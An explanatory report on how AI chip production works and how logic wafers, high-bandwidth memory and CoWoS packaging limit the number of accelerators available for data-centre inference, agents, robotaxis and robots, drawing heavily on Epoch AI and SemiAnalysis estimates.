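# AI chip supply as a limit on running AI at scale in data centres, robotaxis and robots

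## What AI chips do and how they reach a working system

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic of neural networks, the mathematical models behind chatbots, image generators and driving software. Running a neural network requires multiplying and adding very large arrays of numbers. Most of these operations do not depend on each other's results, so an accelerator can carry out thousands of them at once, far more than the general-purpose processor in a laptop. The best-known accelerators are the graphics processing units (GPUs) of the American company Nvidia, which developed from chips for drawing computer graphics. Google designs its own, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and Amazon, AMD and Huawei also design accelerators.

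By late 2025 these five companies had shipped roughly 20 million accelerators, about half of them Nvidia's, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the computing power behind AI. A chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, about as much as a microwave oven. Nvidia's H100, the most widely used model of 2023 and 2024, cost $34,000 at release.

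Companies use accelerators for training and inference. Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the model does its task well. Inference runs the trained model to produce outputs, such as the answer to a question or the next movement of a steering wheel. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4, which it released in 2023, on 25,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, according to Grunewald and Phenicie in *How AI Chips Are Made*. When a training run finishes, its chips are free for other work, but inference continues for as long as the model is in use, because every output requires more arithmetic. If people ask twice as many questions of the same length, the service has to do roughly twice as much arithmetic.

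Demand from training also continues after a model is finished, because developers run many experiments and go on to train the next model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing power in 2025 for research and training and about half for inference, which served around a billion users. In 2024, research and training had taken the larger share. When chips are short, a company can postpone its next training run, but postponing inference means making customers wait or turning them away.

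### The parts of a chip

An AI chip is sold as a package containing several pieces of silicon, called dies. Logic dies do the calculations, and Nvidia's recent Blackwell generation has two in each package. Stacks of memory dies beside them, called high-bandwidth memory (HBM), hold the data the calculations need, including the model's parameters. Ordinary computer memory would deliver the data too slowly, leaving the logic dies idle much of the time.

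The package connects the logic dies to the memory stacks. In CoWoS, the packaging process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, they sit side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon wiring with many short connections. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) explains that conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections into the space. A chip designer therefore cannot take its dies to an ordinary packaging plant.

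TSMC makes nearly all the leading logic dies and also does the packaging. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the HBM. Nvidia designs its chips and outsources the manufacturing.

### From wafer to server

A chip begins as a design for one process node, or generation of manufacturing technology. The manufacturer gives the designer a kit of rules and data for that node, and engineers spend a year or longer turning a list of requirements into a physical layout. A mask maker then uses the layout to produce photomasks, which work somewhat like stencils.

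Fabrication starts with a wafer, a polished disc of very pure silicon 300 mm across. The factory coats the wafer with a light-sensitive chemical, shines ultraviolet light through a photomask to print a pattern, etches the pattern into the material underneath and washes the coating off. It repeats this for each layer, first for the transistors and then for the metal wiring that connects them, in a process with hundreds of steps. Each step treats the entire wafer at once, so dozens of AI dies are made together. The share of dies without defects is called the yield.

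The wafer is then tested and cut into separate dies, and the bad ones are discarded. The good dies go to the packaging line, where they are combined with HBM. A failure at this point is expensive because both the logic and the memory are scrapped. Working packages then go through final assembly and further tests, some at extreme temperatures and voltages.

Epoch AI estimates that the logic die is fabricated roughly 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged roughly 8 weeks before. The chip designer must secure the memory at least 8 weeks ahead, because it has to be on hand when packaging begins. For a chip that shipped on 1 December 2026, TSMC would have been making the logic die around 11 August, and the die would have been packaged with its memory around 6 October.

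These are averages with a good deal of spread, and Epoch's documents differ on the figure for logic dies. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data on chip components uses 10 weeks, with a range of 8 to 14, counted from the day the wafer is finished. That includes one to four weeks for testing and cutting, then about eight for packaging, assembly and final tests. The 16-week figure presumably also includes some of the time the wafer spends in the factory. On either count, most of the chips that will ship in the next two months already exist as logic dies, so a sudden rise in orders can do little to increase their number.

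Before a packaged chip can run a model, an equipment maker mounts it on a circuit board, builds the boards into servers and puts the servers into racks with power supplies, cooling and network cables. Nvidia's most common arrangement for Blackwell chips is a rack of 72 GPUs wired to work together. Engineers then connect the rack in a data centre and load a model into the chips' memory. When someone types a question on a phone, it travels over the internet to the rack, the chips compute the answer one token (a short word or part of one) at a time, and the text travels back.

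Chips can be delivered some time before they are used. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of shipments, counts chips that are ready for installation, whether or not anyone has switched them on. Finished chips can also remain undelivered. Reuters reported that at the end of 2025 Nvidia held around 700,000 finished H200s, the successor to the H100, probably for Chinese customers to whom it could not yet sell them.

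### The binding constraint

Since a chip needs logic, memory and packaging together, the scarcest of them sets the output. Suppose that in one month there are enough logic dies for 100,000 chips, enough HBM for 70,000 and enough packaging capacity for 90,000. Then

output = min(100,000, 70,000, 90,000) = 70,000 chips.

If TSMC makes another 20,000 logic dies, output stays at 70,000 and the surplus dies go into storage. If the memory makers supply enough HBM for another 10,000 chips, output rises to 80,000. Memory is the binding constraint here, because more memory would raise output now and more of the other inputs would not. Once there is enough memory for 90,000 chips, packaging becomes the binding constraint, and more memory will not raise output until packaging expands too. Roughly the reverse happened in 2025, when packaging eased and memory replaced it as the tightest input.

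The idea also applies outside the factory. A data centre with 50,000 chips but only enough electricity for 30,000 is limited by electricity, even if the chips were hard to obtain. A robot maker with plenty of onboard computers but no reliable robot hands is limited by the supply of hands. Chips limit a use of AI only when there is enough of everything else it requires to put more chips to work.

An input can be scarce worldwide and still be available to a particular buyer. Factories for advanced logic also serve makers of phones and personal computers, so an AI company willing to pay more can take some of their share. HBM and CoWoS already go almost entirely to AI, so an AI company that bids more for them mostly takes supply from another AI company. The total supply grows only when someone builds more capacity.

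### Installed chips and new chips

How much AI a company can run depends on how many accelerators it has in service (the stock) and how many more arrive each year (the flow), as an invented example shows.

Suppose one chip can process 1,000 requests an hour. Company A starts the year with 1,000 chips and company B starts with none. Each buys 600 during the year, and A retires 100 worn-out chips. At the end of the year, A has 1,500 chips and can process 1.5 million requests an hour, while B, which bought the same number of chips, can process 600,000.

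Now suppose demand for A's service has reached 1.8 million requests an hour. A needed to buy 900 chips but bought only 600, so it is 300 short. If A had been unable to buy any, the 900 chips it already had in service could still answer 900,000 requests an hour. A shortage of new chips limits growth well before it reduces existing use of AI.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its sales data gives worldwide AI chip sales equivalent to more than 10 million H100s in 2025 and about 20 million cumulatively. The cumulative total includes chips that have since been retired. Epoch assumes that chips typically last three to six years, and most are newer than that, so including retired chips probably makes little difference so far.

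Most of the world's stock of AI computing power is recent because sales have grown so fast. Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, find that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If deliveries grow steadily at that rate and no chips are retired, the most recent year's deliveries make up 60 per cent of the total stock, and the last two years' make up 84 per cent.

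The total is therefore sensitive to any pause in the growth of production. For example, a stock of 100 units might include 60 that arrived in the past year. If deliveries grow 2.5-fold again, 150 more arrive and the stock reaches 250. If factories repeat last year's output, 60 more arrive and the stock reaches 160. A service that had planned to grow in line with the larger stock would then have only 64% of the computing power it expected, even though no factory had cut production.

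### Adding up different chips

A sum of chips means little when one model does several times the work of another. Epoch therefore converts each into H100-equivalents:

H100-equivalents = number of chips × (peak operations per second of the chip ÷ peak operations per second of an H100).

The operations are multiplications and additions on 8-bit numbers, a compact format that developers now use widely for inference and also for training. One TPUv7, a recent Google chip, can perform about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. An A100, an older chip, counts as a little under a third of an H100.

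Converting chip counts to H100-equivalents matters because chips are becoming more powerful as well as more numerous, so a count alone would understate the growth in computing power. In the third quarter of 2026, TPU shipments rose by about 65 per cent on the previous quarter, to roughly 800,000, while their total computing power doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *AI chips*.

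A weakness of the H100-equivalent is that it compares only rated arithmetic speed and ignores memory. A language model's parameters have to move from memory to the logic die for each token it writes, so if the memory is slow, a faster logic die only spends more time idle. The amount of memory also limits how large a model a chip can hold and how many users' conversations it can handle at once. The H200 differs from the H100 mainly in having 141 gigabytes of HBM instead of 80, yet Epoch AI's *AI chip production*, the table of estimates behind its totals, counts each as exactly one H100-equivalent. Google Cloud's *AI accelerator performance and benchmarking*, a guide for customers, also cautions that limited memory bandwidth can keep a chip with a high advertised speed from performing well.

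In November 2026, Epoch introduced an index that compares chips by their memory and the connections between them as well as by arithmetic (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* uses this index to estimate that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. By that estimate, a count in H100-equivalents understated the growth in this kind of capacity by a factor of nearly two.

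The H100-equivalent is still the most practical unit for adding up chip production across companies, and most published supply estimates use it or a similar unit. But it is a poor guide to how many people a given set of chips can serve.

### Data centres and onboard computers

So far the chips have been in data centres, where many users share them. When one person stops sending requests, the same chip can process someone else's, and the data centre's location matters little to either user.

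Robotaxis, and robots that must keep their balance or avoid people, run their models on an onboard computer because they cannot depend on a mobile connection for decisions such as whether to brake at speed. Each machine needs its own computer, which does not run models for other machines when its own is parked or charging. The computer must also fit in a small space and run on limited battery power. These computers generally use LPDDR, the low-power memory found in phones, instead of HBM, so they do not need CoWoS packaging to connect the memory. Epoch's counts exclude Nvidia's chips for self-driving cars and robots. These chips bring in far less revenue than Nvidia's data-centre products, which have accounted for close to 90 per cent of the company's revenue in recent years.

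A company that operates robotaxis or robots may still need data-centre accelerators to train its models and sometimes to run the slower parts of them, such as interpreting a spoken instruction. The onboard computer's logic die may come from the same advanced factories as those accelerators, and its memory comes largely from the companies that make HBM. In 2025, demand for AI chips pushed up memory prices for makers of phones, games consoles and cars.

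## How many chips a given amount of AI use requires

The number of chips a service needs depends on how many tokens it must produce at its busiest moment and how many each chip can produce:

chips needed = peak tokens per second ÷ (tokens per second per chip × utilisation).

Peak demand matters more than average demand because a data centre cannot make tokens at night and store them for the afternoon. Utilisation is the share of a chip's tested rate that the service gets from it at the peak. It is below 100 per cent because operators keep spare capacity for sudden bursts, some chips are under repair, and others hold a model that few people are using.

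An operator can predict peak demand fairly well from past traffic. The rate per chip is harder to estimate, because the same chip may produce a hundred tokens per second or several thousand, depending on the model, the length of the prompts and how fast each user expects the answer.

### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two phases. In the prompt phase, or prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens at once. For each token, they compute a set of numbers and store it in the key-value (KV) cache, so they don't have to reprocess the whole prompt for every new token. In the answer phase, or decoding, the model produces one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it.

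Both phases involve arithmetic and moving data out of memory. The two can overlap, so Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) takes the slower of them as the time for each phase:

time = max(time for arithmetic, time for moving data).

Every token requires about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for each parameter the model uses. When a chip reads a prompt of 8,000 tokens, it can fetch each parameter from memory once and use it 8,000 times, so the arithmetic takes longer than the fetching. When it writes the answer, it has to fetch the parameters again for every token, so the usual limit on its speed is memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from the HBM to the logic die.

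This gives an upper bound on the speed of a single answer:

tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of parameters read per token.

Nvidia's Blackwell chips have a memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes (8,000 gigabytes) per second. If a chip has to read 100 GB of parameters for each token, it can generate at most 8,000 ÷ 100 = 80 tokens per second. A faster logic die would not raise this limit, because the limit depends on how fast the chip reads from memory. Storing each parameter in half as many bits would raise it to 160 tokens per second, since the chip would read only 50 GB per token.

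Real systems run well below this bound. *InferenceX Articles*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, calculates the bound for GLM-5, a Chinese model, on a server of eight Blackwell chips with a combined bandwidth of 64 TB per second. With four-bit parameters, the model reads about 21 GB per token, so the bound is about 3,000 tokens per second. Eight-bit parameters double the amount read and halve the bound to about 1,500. The fastest software that SemiAnalysis tested on the eight-bit version reached 500 tokens per second. Much of the gap comes from the time a chip spends starting and coordinating thousands of small programs, which more bandwidth would not shorten.

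### Batching and long contexts

Serving one user at a time would waste most of a chip. Operators therefore combine many users' requests into a batch, so that the chip reads the parameters once and produces the next token for everyone. It must also read each user's KV cache. As long as bandwidth is the limit,

total tokens per second = B × bandwidth ÷ (parameters + B × cache per user),

where B is the number of users in the batch.

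The same chip has 192 GB of memory, and with the same model each user needs a 1 GB cache. A single user gets 79 tokens per second. With 50 users, each gets 53 tokens per second, a third less, but the chip's total output is about 2,700 tokens per second, 34 times the output with one user. The memory left after loading the model's parameters has room for 92 users, who together get about 3,800 tokens per second.

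If the conversations are ten times as long, each cache takes up 10 GB and only nine users fit. The chip's total output then drops to about 380 tokens per second, a tenth of what it was.

Larger batches also stop helping once arithmetic becomes the slower part. Epoch AI modelled this for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 Blackwell chips, with prompts of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000. In theory, the rack produces about 1,150 tokens per second for a single user and 667,000 in total for 870 users. Adding more users beyond that slows everyone down without raising the total. With prompts of 25,000 tokens, the rack reaches this limit at 130 users.

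AI agents have much longer contexts than chatbots. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) replayed recorded sessions of coding agents and found a median of 88,000 input tokens and 413 output tokens per request. Most of the input repeats earlier steps, and chips can skip the arithmetic for the repeated part if its cache is still in memory, though keeping the cache there takes up space.

Their comparison of two Nvidia chips shows how much that space matters. The B300 has 50 per cent more memory than the B200, but a server of eight B300s could hold the caches for almost twice as many tokens, 43 million against 22 million. The parameters of the test model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, take up about 800 GB on either server. That leaves about 740 GB on eight B200s, which have 192 GB each, and about 1,500 GB on eight B300s, which have 288 GB each. With 384 sessions running, the B300 server still found 91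 per cent of the repeated input in its HBM. The B200 server found 73 per cent with 196 sessions and had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory.

### Chips for a million agents

Suppose that a million agents each write 50 tokens per second, on chips that can each produce 5,000 tokens per second across all their users, at 50 per cent utilisation. Then

chips needed = (1,000,000 × 50) ÷ (5,000 × 0.5) = 20,000.

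That is a small number compared with the millions of accelerators sold each year. But published tests show that the result depends heavily on the 5,000 figure.

In May 2026, SemiAnalysis' *GB300 NVL72 vs GB200 NVL72 Inference Performance & Perf per Dollar* measured DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, with prompts of 8,192 tokens and answers of 1,024. When each user received 50 tokens per second, a GB300 chip processed 941 tokens per second, including prompts. Answers made up a ninth of those tokens, so the chip generated about 105 answer tokens per second, and a million agents would need about 956,000 chips.

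The table repeats the calculation at other speeds, and also for Epoch AI's modelled estimates for Kimi K2.6, all at 50 per cent utilisation.

| Basis | Prompt length (tokens) | Speed per agent (tokens/s) | Answer tokens per chip per second | Chips for a million agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | – | 50 | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 8,192 | 20 | 1,045 | 38,000 |
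| Same test | 8,192 | 27 | 687 | 79,000 |
| Same test | 8,192 | 36 | 226 | 318,000 |
| Same test | 8,192 | 50 | 105 | 956,000 |
| Epoch AI, Kimi K2.6 | 8,000 | 35 | 5,900 | 12,000 |
| Same model | 25,000 | 35 | 1,800 | 40,000 |
| Same model | 128,000 | 35 | 150 | 480,000 |

Faster responses require many more chips because they require smaller batches. An agent that writes 50 tokens per second does two and a half times the work of one that writes 20, but it needs 25 times as many chips. The 50-token figure is rough because SemiAnalysis interpolated it between widely spaced measurements. Its later tests with agent sessions found a similar drop in throughput. Increasing the speed for each user from 96 to 159 tokens per second cut a GB300's throughput from about 103,000 tokens per second to 6,900. Those totals are mostly cached input, so they cannot go into the table.

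At about 35 tokens per second and 8,000-token prompts, the figures from Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis differ by a factor of 26. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters for each token and Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion, which explains a factor of about 1.5. Epoch AI also assumes a gain of 1.6 to 2 times from speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass. SemiAnalysis ran its test without speculative decoding.

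Software probably explains most of the remaining difference. Epoch AI calculated what a full, well-tuned rack could do, using a formula it had fitted to mostly smaller systems. SemiAnalysis measured what a new model achieved soon after release. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) observed that engineers were improving the model's settings almost daily at that time. The low estimate is best taken as a target for good engineering.

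The number of chips also depends on model size. A model that uses twice as many parameters per token needs about twice the arithmetic and has to move more data. DeepSeek-R1, an older model with less than half as many parameters as V4-Pro, ran at 1.56 million tokens per second on 288 Blackwell Ultra chips with requests arriving live, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform*. At that rate, about 5,400 tokens per second per chip, the requirement would fall back to about 18,500 chips, but the test did not require 50 tokens per second for each user.

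Artificial Analysis directly measures how many coding agents a system can serve at 20, 60 or 180 tokens per second. Its benchmark replays coding sessions with a mean input of about 27,000 tokens. Nvidia's GB300 handled 57.5 agents per chip and the older H200 handled 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*, presumably at the slowest of those speeds. At 50 per cent utilisation, a million agents would need about 35,000 GB300s or 1.4 million H200s. The GB300 does well despite the long inputs because the benchmark lets the system reuse its caches. The gap between the chips is somewhat exaggerated, since Nvidia tuned the GB300 itself while Artificial Analysis set up the H200.

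### How much AI people use

Google is one of the few companies that publish their traffic in tokens. In October 2026 its models were processing nearly 32 billion tokens a minute for outside developers, or about 530 million a second (Rijo, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, 2026). That was about 4.6 times the seven billion a minute of a year earlier (Alphabet, *2025 Q3 Earnings Call*, 2025). These figures exclude Google's own products, such as the summaries in its search engine. With those included, Google was processing about 1.2 billion tokens a second by spring 2026.

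Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together were processing 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second. If that total includes eight prompt tokens for every answer token, about 560 million answer tokens were generated each second. Epoch AI estimates that the newest Nvidia chips sold by the end of 2025, which provide about 40 per cent of the world's AI computing power, could generate 20 billion answer tokens a second with short prompts and 500 million with prompts of 128,000 tokens.

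On those figures, there would be more than enough chips for ordinary chatbot use. But the calculation assumes that the chips are used only to run a well-tuned model the size of Kimi K2.6. Epoch AI guesses that leading models such as GPT-5.5 are considerably larger, and much of the world's computing power is used for other things.

OpenAI used about half of its computing power for research and training in 2025. Final training runs are a small part of such work. According to Epoch AI, most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments, and the same is true of other developers.

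Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five best-equipped AI developers together used less than half of the world's AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent. If half of OpenAI's share went to inference, 5 to 8 per cent of the world's AI computing power was serving its roughly one billion users. Other chips run the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, models for images or biology, and cloud customers' workloads. At Meta, recommendation systems used about half of the computing power in mid-2025.

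### Whether efficiency will end the shortage

The chip shortage might disappear without any new factories if each chip produces more tokens every year or smaller models replace large ones. Epoch AI found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the level. If the number of chips needed fell as fast as the price, even the slowest of those rates would let a company serve last year's users, at last year's quality, with a ninth of the chips.

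Prices also reflect profit margins and cheaper hardware, so they are an imperfect measure of chip time. Gains on the same hardware tend to be smaller. Tunguz's *One trillion tokens per day. Is that a lot?* quotes a 2025 report by Microsoft that software alone had given it 90 per cent more tokens from the same GPU in a year. Nvidia raised performance on an old model, Llama 3.1 405B, to 1.5 times its previous level, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs*. SemiAnalysis recorded a hundredfold improvement on DeepSeek V4 in 26 days, but the starting point was launch-day software that engineers had barely begun to tune.

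The usual reply is that use has grown faster. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from a Washington think tank, argues that rising demand has overwhelmed the gains in efficiency. How many more chips a company needs depends on the ratio between the two:

growth in chips needed = growth in tokens ÷ growth in tokens per chip.

If a company's token volume grows 4.6-fold, as Google's developer traffic did, and each chip produces 1.9 times as many tokens, as Microsoft's did, the company needs 2.4 times as many chips. If each chip instead produced nine times as many tokens, the company would need about half as many chips as before.

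The ninefold gain doesn't apply to the many people who want better quality than last year's. When a small model catches up with an old large one, chatbot users may switch to it, but programmers switch to the newest large model and give it longer tasks. Chiam, Xie and Wang's main example in *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (2026) is Anthropic, which added $6 billion of annualised revenue in February 2026, largely through its coding agent. They believe Anthropic would have added more with more computing power.

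How far demand has outrun supply is less certain. Epoch AI estimated that demand was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to serve a given model was growing 3.4-fold. The tenfold figure looks high. Google processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, and its rate in spring 2026 works out to about 3,100 trillion a month. That is roughly fourfold growth a year, only a little faster than the growth in capacity.

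The stronger evidence for a chip shortage is that people now want AI to do work that involves longer prompts and more requests. Epoch AI estimates that an answer token takes more than three times as much chip capacity with a 25,000-token prompt as with an 8,000-token one, and about 40 times as much with a 128,000-token prompt. Reusing caches reduces the extra capacity needed, but agents also make far more requests than people do. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, about 23 million per person per day. Epoch AI calculates that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily as those at Meta or Apple, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion answer tokens a second.

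Rental prices suggest that AI use has so far grown faster than efficiency. The price of renting an H100 rose in 2026, when the chip was three years old, which would be hard to explain if efficiency gains had made chips plentiful. If adoption levelled off while efficiency kept improving at close to its recent pace, there would soon be a surplus of chips.

### Turning chips into AI workers

Some forecasters convert a stock of chips into a number of AI workers to estimate how much labour AI could supply. They work out how many tokens the chips can process in a day and divide by the number of tokens a model needs to do one person's daily work.

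In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* estimated how many tokens OpenAI could process a day. It put OpenAI's inference chips at the equivalent of 480,000 H100s and assumed that they ran at 5 to 30 per cent of their rated speed, giving about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could process 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. A separate estimate, based on the number of ChatGPT messages, was 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two into a median of 19 trillion.

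It then estimated the number of tokens in a day's work in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or around 240,000 tokens in eight hours. That implies 80 million workers. Alternatively, GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a full day. That implies 2.4 to 24 million workers. The combined estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent range from 400,000 to 300 million.

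The count covers only tasks that the models can already do, so it doesn't show how many jobs AI could take over. Even for those tasks, the result depends more on how many tokens a day's work takes than on the number of chips. *AI energy forecasts may be missing large-scale inference* argues that harder work with more context might take tens or hundreds of millions of tokens a day. At 100 million, OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would support only 190,000 workers. The result also depends on whether the token count includes cached input, which makes up most of an agent's tokens but takes little arithmetic.

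Other methods don't require an estimate of tokens per workday. One divides OpenAI's daily operations by a common estimate for the human brain, 10¹⁵ operations a second. This gives only about 100,000 workers, but there is little reason to expect a language model to need as much arithmetic as a brain for the same task. Milkweed's *Compute as People* instead estimates from prices that an H100 does an hour of expert work in half an hour. At that rate, OpenAI's 480,000 H100s would do the work of 960,000 people at any moment. Running all day, they would cover 2.9 million eight-hour shifts, which is reasonably close to Epoch AI's median.

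These conversions depend mainly on arithmetic speed or its price. The *Compute Forecast* from AI 2027, a scenario about rapid AI progress, instead uses memory bandwidth to estimate how many AI research agents a developer could run. Memory bandwidth is the better measure for agents with long contexts, because when they generate text they reach the limit of memory bandwidth before that of arithmetic speed.

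## Logic wafers and packaging, and which step limits chip output

All these estimates take the number of chips as given. How fast that number can grow depends on the scarcest of three inputs: logic dies, memory and packaging. Logic and packaging plants count their capacity in wafers and memory makers count theirs in gigabytes, so to compare them one has to convert each into finished chips:

chips = packaging yield × min(good logic dies ÷ logic dies per chip, HBM ÷ HBM per chip, packaging wafers × packages per wafer).

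A failed package wastes the logic and memory inside it, so the number of finished chips scales with packaging yield. This loss is now small, as TSMC's CoWoS yields have passed 98 per cent, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026).

### From wafers to chips

A wafer 300 mm across has an area of about 70,700 mm², which on paper is enough for 88 dies of 800 mm². But rectangular dies cannot fill a circle, and any that would overhang the edge are useless. A standard approximation subtracts them:

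dies per wafer ≈ πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A),

where d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of one die. For a die of 800 mm² this gives 88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8, or 64 whole dies. The logic die of Nvidia's H100 is about this size. Dies cannot get much larger, because a standard lithography machine prints an area of at most 26 by 33 mm (858 mm²) at a time.

Some of the 64 dies will have defects. If defects fall at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of dies without any is

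yield = e^(−A × D).

At an assumed 0.05 defects per cm², a die of 8 cm² has a yield of e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent, which leaves 43 good dies per wafer. If the die is half that size, the wafer holds 143 and 82 per cent are good, which gives 117 good dies and over a third more working silicon in total. This is one reason designers build large processors from several dies. They can also switch off the damaged part of a die and sell the rest, which raises the usable share. Epoch AI assumes yields of 50 to 85 per cent for logic dies on advanced nodes.

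Suppose a company wants a million chips, each with two 800 mm² logic dies, and 98 per cent of packages work. Then

logic wafers = 2,000,000 ÷ (64 × 0.67 × 0.98) ≈ 48,000.

Packaging uses more wafers per chip than logic does. The interposer, the layer of silicon wiring under the dies, has to be large enough for both logic dies and all the memory stacks. If its area is 2,500 mm², about three times that of the largest printable die, the same formula gives 14 interposers per wafer, so a million chips need about 73,000 packaging wafers.

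The world also has far fewer packaging wafers than advanced logic wafers. For chips produced in 2025, Epoch AI estimates the available supply at 3.2 to 3.5 million advanced logic wafers and 580,000 to 625,000 CoWoS packaging wafers. The million chips in the example would use about 1.4 per cent of the logic wafers and 12 per cent of the packaging wafers.

### Epoch AI's study of chip components

Epoch AI made this comparison for actual chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. It started with its estimates of chip sales, most of which it derives by dividing a company's AI chip revenue by estimated chip prices. It then added chips that the companies had made but not sold. For Nvidia and AMD, it inferred the number of unsold chips from the value of inventory on their balance sheets, including chips that export controls had left without a buyer. Finally, it calculated how many wafers and how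 much HBM all these chips required, much as in the example above, using estimates of each chip model's die size, yield and memory.

Estimating the total supply took a different method for each input:

- For logic, Epoch AI divided TSMC's revenue from each process node by the price of a wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $8.01 billion from 3 nm wafers. At $20,000 each, that is about 400,000 wafers. TSMC has roughly 90 per cent of the world's capacity, so the global figure is about 445,000.
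- TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity. Epoch AI used analysts' figures of 35,000 to 40,000 CoWoS wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025, and assumed steady growth in between.
- For HBM it used the size of the market in dollars, which the memory maker Micron put at $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025.

A chip that ships in January contains parts from the previous year, so Epoch AI also counted supply from an earlier period. For logic dies, it compared 2025 chips with wafers from September 2024 to August 2025. Without this shift, the four companies' shares would have been too low, because supply was growing.

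Many of these inputs are uncertain, so Epoch AI gave each a lowest, a most likely and a highest value and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation picks a random value for every input from its range, calculates the shares, and repeats this many times. The published result is the median, with a range that covers the middle 90 per cent of the runs. Because the simulation picks each value independently, the range will be too narrow if several inputs are wrong in the same direction.

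The four companies used over 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic wafers. Epoch AI's longer, quarter-by-quarter analysis gives 87 per cent of CoWoS, 90 per cent of HBM and 10 per cent of logic. Apple probably used more 3 nm wafers than all four companies combined.

Epoch AI concludes that packaging and memory were the main limits on AI chip production in 2025. An AI company could easily afford to outbid phone and computer makers for logic wafers. At $17,500 for a 5 nm wafer, the chip in the example contains about $830 worth of logic, while an H100 sold for $34,000. But TSMC does not simply sell to the highest bidder. On the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, C.C. Wei, ruled out sudden large price rises because customers could not survive them.

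The shares are not equally good evidence of a shortage. HBM is used almost only in AI chips, so AI chip makers would buy nearly all of it even in a glut. Epoch AI also measures HBM supply by sales, which leaves out any idle production lines. The evidence that memory was short is that memory makers had sold out. The CoWoS share is better evidence because it compares use with capacity, so idle lines would lower it. AI's low share of logic wafers does not mean that factories had spare capacity, since other customers were keeping them busy.

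Epoch AI admits several weaknesses. Companies report revenue for whole divisions, so its chip counts depend on assumptions about prices and about which models were selling. Those assumptions are least reliable when one generation is replacing another. Neither TSMC nor the designers publish yields or the number of dies per wafer. Companies also don't say what their inventories consist of, and Epoch AI had no inventory figures for Google and Amazon, so it probably understates their use.

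Some of Epoch AI's estimates can be checked against other sources. Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of H20s, a chip for the Chinese market, after the United States restricted their export. Dividing that sum by Epoch AI's estimate of what an H20 costs to make gives 600,000 to 700,000 chips, as others had reported. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia used 187,000 CoWoS wafers in 2024, close to JP Morgan's figure of 192,000. Its quarterly estimates of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2025 are 4 to 13 per cent above those of SemiAnalysis. Errors of this size would not change the main result, because even if the four companies had used twice as much logic as Epoch AI thinks, they would still have used less than a quarter of the supply.

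### From packaging to memory

The four companies used 98 per cent of CoWoS capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity from about 39,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to about 66,000 a month at the end of 2025, and the four companies' share fell to between 83 and 86 per cent for the rest of 2025. Epoch AI warns that the figure for early 2025 is sensitive to small changes in the assumed timing, because demand and supply were so close.

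By mid-2025, the packaging shortage had eased for some versions of CoWoS but not others. Stocks of chips packaged with the simpler CoWoS-S were building up, while CoWoS-L, which Nvidia's Blackwell chips need, was still in short supply.

Meanwhile, memory became scarcer. The four companies' share of HBM rose from about 64 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 to 97 per cent a year later. The earlier figure is lower partly because Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before American export controls took effect. Nvidia also needed more HBM per chip, because its B300 carries more than three times as much memory as the H100.

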